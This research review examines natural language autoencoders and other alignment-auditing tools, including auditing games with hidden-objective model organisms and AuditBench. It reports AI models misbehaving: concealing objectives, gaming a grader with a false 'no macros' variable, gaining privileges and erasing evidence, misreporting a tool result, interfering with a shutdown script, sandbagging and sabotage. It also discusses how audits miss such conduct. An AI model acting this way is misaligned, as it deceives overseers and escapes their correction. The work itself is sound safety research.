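Dingeto tested for such a code by giving the explanations to a reconstructor that had never been trained on that verbalizer's output. A reconstructor trained on true descriptions would turn "Paris" into a vector for Paris, so the reconstruction would fail if the verbalizer had used the word to stand for something else. Dingeto tried this on small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in templates, so the correct content of each activation was known.

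All five NLAs trained in the usual way developed codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false words. With the independent reconstructor, the share of these false claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse. In one marketplace run, the code used a detail that hadn't yet appeared in the text when the activation was recorded, so the activation couldn't have contained it. The verbalizer was using that part of its sentence to send other information.

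Codes may be easier to develop in these templates than in ordinary language, where the verbalizer can write many true things and the reconstructor starts with knowledge of what words mean. So we can't conclude that Anthropic's NLAs contain such codes. But the paraphrase tests don't rule them out, and it would also be useful to test explanations with an independent reconstructor.

### Content that doesn't reach the text

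Explanations can also mislead by leaving things out. Dingeto found that sometimes the information is missing from the activation, and sometimes it is there but the verbalizer doesn't report it. In the marketplace scenes, a linear probe read some details correctly 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. Chalnev's multiplications showed the same problem.

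These failures can involve content that is easy to put into words, such as a digit. Other content may be harder to express, such as an activation that is a precise mixture of many features. "Mostly legal and somewhat French" only roughly conveys 0.8 legal and 0.6 French. The verbalizer could in principle write the numbers, but its warm start trained it to write short prose. The variance that an NLA fails to explain could include many small differences like this, along with some that matter.

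Denamganaï points out that content from earlier tokens can also reach later ones through attention without passing through the activation that the NLA describes. An explanation that doesn't mention a plan is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### Changing how the verbalizer is rewarded

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reconstruction task. The usual reconstructor must output a single vector, so some correct information earns no reward. They illustrate this with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but a reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) still has a squared error of either 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer earns no extra reward for saying "horizontal".

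Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy copy = a · h + b · noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise added to it. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally close to it, but an explanation that describes the activation as horizontal shows that (1, 0) is the right one. The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors across many noise levels, so an explanation that narrows down the possible activations improves the reward even when it doesn't change their average.

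The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

| Subject model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not released | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were also better written and about as informative. The improvement is substantial, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward also doesn't require claims to be true. In the Berlin example, "Paris" narrows the possibilities to exactly the right activation, so the false code would get the highest reward here too. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favor unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make it harder to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

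### Training the subject to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the subject model instead. The method, RECAP, adds linear probes during the subject's training and rewards the subject for keeping chosen facts readable:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w · probe loss

Here w sets how much readability matters. On the template texts, new probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, even when an independent reconstructor did the scoring. The codes disappeared, and the subject model became only very slightly worse at predicting text.

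The results were weaker on Pythia 160M, a small pretrained language model. When the verbalizer said a word had occurred in the text, it was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP. False words that the reconstruction depended on became less common but didn't disappear. A probe on the same activations was right about 80 per cent of the time when set to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer, which means the explanations still failed to convey much of the information in the activations.

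RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and a probe can read those without an NLA. It may be mainly useful for checking the verbalizer. On Pythia, a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5 per cent of the time with RECAP and 82.3 per cent without it. But applying RECAP to a finished model requires more training, and its effect faded within a few hundred steps when training continued without the probes. RECAP also doesn't ensure that the model uses the information. When Dingeto altered the readable content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

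### Rewarding claims that pass a check

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for individual claims that pass a check. When Dingeto rewarded it for grounded claims, the reward went up, but an independent check found no more of them than before. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences in ways that changed what the metric counted. Several changes, including a direct reward for truth, failed to close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe on Pythia.

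Denamganaï suggests training the reconstructor and verbalizer to rank true explanations above false ones. If s is the score of an explanation, the added loss would be

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(best false alternative))

This loss is zero only when the true explanation wins by at least the margin γ. It would penalize the Berlin code, because under that code "Paris" must lose to "Berlin". But someone has to supply the labels, and for ordinary text the easy labels to get describe the input. Lek and colleagues warn that training on the source text could bias explanations away from what can be read from the activation alone. The verbalizer might make fewer mistakes just by getting better at text inversion.

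Labels for internal states would have to come from experiments. Šekrst and Geld propose editing a claim about what an activation does, turning the edit into a steering vector, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They would label any claim that hasn't passed such a test a hypothesis and list it separately. Denamganaï proposes steering a model in two ways while keeping the transcript the same. Anyone who reads only the transcript could then only guess which state the model was in, so a reader that does better than chance must be using the activations. Researchers would still need to confirm that steering produced the intended state, for example by checking how the model continues the conversation.

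## Do these tools help an investigator find what a model hides?

An explanation that gets most details wrong can still point an investigator in the right direction, and an accurate one is of little use if it only repeats the transcript. Researchers therefore also judge these tools by what investigators find with them, usually in an *auditing game*. One team trains a model organism with a secret, and investigators try to discover the secret. Researchers then compare success rates with different tools to see how much each one helps.

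Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games in March 2025 as a way to test whether audits work. The secret in their game involves *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained. It first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, the investigator has to find out that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, and not just notice a habit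 such as adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the game detected the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with language model agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

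If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Running many agents helped less than independence would imply, perhaps because they often made the same mistakes or because a correct finding is hard to recognize among wrong ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agent on the same game it used for testing.

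Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, but both may have helped in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

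### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with NLAs. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could always prompt the model organism, and the researchers varied its other tools. The table combines their results with the win rates in Anthropic's summary.

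| Training data the auditor could search | With the NLA | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, as search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Won more often | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then ran the NLA on the response. Some NLA explanations described this as a known reward model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An SAE learns its features from its own training data, and this one's data included nothing about the Oxford paper.

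The verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the fake documents. It might have read only "chocolate recipe" from the activation and supplied the rest from its weights. This makes little difference to an auditor, who could build a verbalizer from a suspect model in the same way. But it leaves unclear whether the activation itself contained the motive. Giving the same activations to a verbalizer built from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to find out.

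The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Auditors who could search only the pretraining text did better than those who could search everything. Sonnet 4.6 seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so it mostly searched data from those stages when it had them. With only pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. Ordinary search was the better tool when the training data described what the model was hiding and the auditor looked in the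 right place. Anthropic argues for NLAs on the grounds that in practice the relevant data may be extremely rare, or the misalignment may not come from any particular data.

The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect the model's odd habits, and didn't significantly increase the number found. The scoring is also somewhat open to question, because the researchers extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The old rule undervalued reports that relied on such evidence, but the change is likely to raise the scores of tools that read activations.

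A win rate of 15 per cent is much better than 3 per cent, but it says little about a model in which an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that the audit finds such motives 15 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

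or still almost 9 per cent.

### AuditBench

A tool could do well in one game because it happens to suit that game's secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They also trained all the models not to confess. Half were trained only on examples of good concealment, while the others were also penalized for confessing, which worked better.

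The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. *Prefilling* starts the model's answer with words the investigator chooses. *User persona sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Text completion* has it continue raw text without a chat format. Investigators use them because a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

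| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefilling, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. Activation oracles and one form of steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little. On models with the stronger training against confession, the five tools lowered the success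 rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Some tools helped much more with particular models than they did on average. One model opposed the regulation of AI, but only when users discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about policy, and it then succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a second model. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

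Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can bring up the right evidence without improving the audit. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give several reasons for it:

- Agents often ignored their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.
- Some tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.
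- Agents didn't always understand the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

An agent more capable than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools also took their activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular situations. AuditBench didn't test NLAs, which were published later. The results show that a tool's success in a separate test may not carry over to an investigation, but given these limits, they don't show that reading activations is a poor way to audit.

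No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, also have limits. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, they weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Longer training can make an NLA worse for audits

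A win rate combines many tasks, but an auditor needs to know whether a tool is good at particular ones. Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing tested some of these tasks separately in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using NLAs for Qwen3 8B.

Besides essay writers' native languages, the tests also covered the age of a blog's author and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text. But when both models were given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen. An investigator may therefore learn as much by giving the text to a stronger model.

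Another test was whether a judge could work out why the model had made a mistake. Qwen received 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked answer to the last question but answered correctly without the square, so the square had misled it. In other cases it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. The judge had to use the NLA's explanation at the final square to distinguish the two cases. This is harder than reporting what the square marks, because the judge must infer what Qwen would have answered without it.

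All the scores improved considerably in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, training up to 500 steps had mixed effects:

- The NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that researchers had added to the activations, for most of the training.
- Scores for the misleading mark and the blog author's age stayed roughly flat.
- Scores for the historical period fell, as did those for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem.

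Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so longer training replaces them with words that contribute more. The misleading mark may be a different problem. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about that.

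Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by using a language model to reward true ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. For an announcement about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised NLA's explanation described the setting only as probably a university. Using the reward only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

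To reduce the computation needed for long transcripts, they also averaged the activations in a window of neighbouring tokens and described the average. This works only for information that many tokens share. If a secret word appears in one activation out of 16, averaging leaves it with a sixteenth of its strength, and the NLAs recovered fewer secret words as the window grew. But when Qwen had invented a record or citation, every activation in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal it. Averaging removed unrelated details, so detection improved as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage.

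### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6

An audit of a new model has no known answer to check against, so researchers have to confirm each finding in some other way. For the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, they eventually found independent confirmation in the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. As in the Russian transcript, the explanations mentioned the eventual language early and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The Russian transcript's prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". It seemed to infer that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in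 the original language, and they later found such examples.

This is probably the best evidence that an NLA has helped in a real audit, because the training data confirmed the hypothesis. A comparison would make it more convincing, because an investigator who saw only the Russian answers might also have thought to check for training examples with mismatched languages. The researchers don't report how long that would have taken.

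The researchers also studied why Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

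They checked this account with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much individual features affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for 92 at the tool's result. This supports the claim about the early calculation. The claim about intent depends more on the NLA, whose explanations could have missed a plan present at another layer or token.

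Besides NLAs, the audit used SAE features and an activation oracle. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports its pre-release tests, describes the model refusing to help make safety evaluations more realistic. The model said the work would undermine safety evaluations, which made little sense because the aim was to improve them. The auditors worried that this was a cover story. SAE features related to harm and deception were active on the request, before the model began its reply, and the activation oracle also described a harmful request. No further features for concealment or false excuses appeared during the reply. Anthropic therefore thinks the model really regarded the task as harmful.

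The features active on the request are reasonable evidence for this. The absence of other features during the reply is weaker evidence, since SAEs miss many of a model's concepts. One of the oracle's answers also wrongly described the request as being about creating malware or a backdoor.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs turned up reasoning about grading that the model had not expressed in words. One training task prohibited macros, but Mythos Preview used one and added a variable to its script stating that it had used none. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanations described a presumed grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it.

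An auditor could find the macro and the false statement by reading the script. The NLA added an account of the motive, which is the hardest part to check. The variable could also be an attempt to satisfy the wording of the instructions, without any thought of a grader. In a separate investigation, an early Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report from the system card that NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. This explanation is easier to believe because removing the evidence itself points to the same motive.

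### Measuring awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves better than it otherwise would. A model sometimes writes that a scenario looks like a test, but it may also suspect this without writing it down. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the Opus 4.6 system card, which says the model can often tell evaluations from real use even when it doesn't mention it.

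Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this with an NLA. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation showed awareness of a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent.

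They applied this to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On ten of them, the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed any awareness. The NLA indicated awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts on a test of destructive actions while coding, and in 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

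They estimated the *noise floor*, the rate to expect when no test is taking place, from ordinary transcripts of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. The method counted 2 of 50 as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. A result slightly above 5 per cent therefore isn't strong evidence of awareness, though 26 per cent is clearly higher than this range. The rate in ordinary Claude.ai conversations is more reassuring, at below 1 per cent.

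The percentages don't tell us how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They depend on the number of tokens sampled and on the rule that one positive explanation is enough. Suppose each explanation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a false positive, independently of the others. The chance of at least one among 50 is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 500 tokens, it would be about 39 per cent. The method can also miss awareness that appears in only a small part of a response. If 1 per cent of the tokens reveal it, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Something like this probably happened in a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, where the NLA indicated awareness less often than the model expressed it. But sampling can't account for the whole gap, because even tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion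 had explanations that didn't mention it.

Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have changed. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't say so, and used it to steer the model. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This evidence is less persuasive because the NLA may simply have described the added vector.

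They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise. Rewriting the prompts avoids the problem with steering, but it also makes them look less like an exam, so the NLA could be describing the format of the text rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers designed the judge to distinguish the two, but one excerpt that counted as awareness only described the text as consistent with SWE-bench's format.

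The researchers recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how suspicious the model is. They mention the much simpler alternative of asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but they prefer the NLA because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might not answer honestly. Both are good reasons for caution, but the researchers didn't report a comparison of the two methods, and a linear probe would avoid the same problems with much less compute.

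### Later models and other developers

Anthropic kept using NLAs after Mythos Preview. While training Claude Opus 4.8, its researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This conclusion combines many kinds of evidence, so we can't tell from it how much the interpretability tools contributed.

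OpenAI has concentrated on finding the SAE features responsible for a known behaviour. It used to compare two closely related models, only one of which behaved badly, and test the features whose activations differed most. OpenAI notes that these features need not cause the behaviour, and that investigators often don't have two such models. It now selects features by their estimated effect on the output. This helps investigators who have already seen the bad behaviour, whereas an NLA is also meant to help them notice it. Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini's interference with a shutdown script without using activations.

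An audit should also avoid flagging harmless models, but most auditing games don't test this because every model in them has a hidden problem to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

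### How much planted secrets can tell us

Auditing games depend on planted secrets because researchers need to know the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. They cite a 2025 finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that developed gradually over long and varied training might not leave such a clear trace. The method of planting can also matter a great deal. In AuditBench, text completion with a second model found over 80 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, but brought only modest gains on those learned from conversations.

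Some planted secrets may instead be unrealistically hard to find. The strongest training in AuditBench specifically punished confessions, which an ordinary developer has no reason to do. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models best resemble future ones, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Training might also teach a subject model to mislead the reader model that interprets it.

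Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give the scores. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues for turning auditing into a field that makes measurable progress. Richard Ngo strongly disagrees in a comment on the essay. He thinks great science comes from new concepts, which researchers can't compare numerically with the old ones. If he is right, a tool that changed how people understand models could look useless in today's games. But without games of some kind, it would be hard to notice that a promising tool sends investigators after false leads.

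Most of these results come from people at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and much of the work evaluates the company's own tools on its own models. The results haven't always favoured those tools. AuditBench found that prompting beat the interpretability methods, and Mossing, who helped develop NLAs, also co-wrote the study that found longer training can make them worse. Researchers elsewhere can repeat both studies, which used open models, but not the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because only Anthropic has access to those models' activations.
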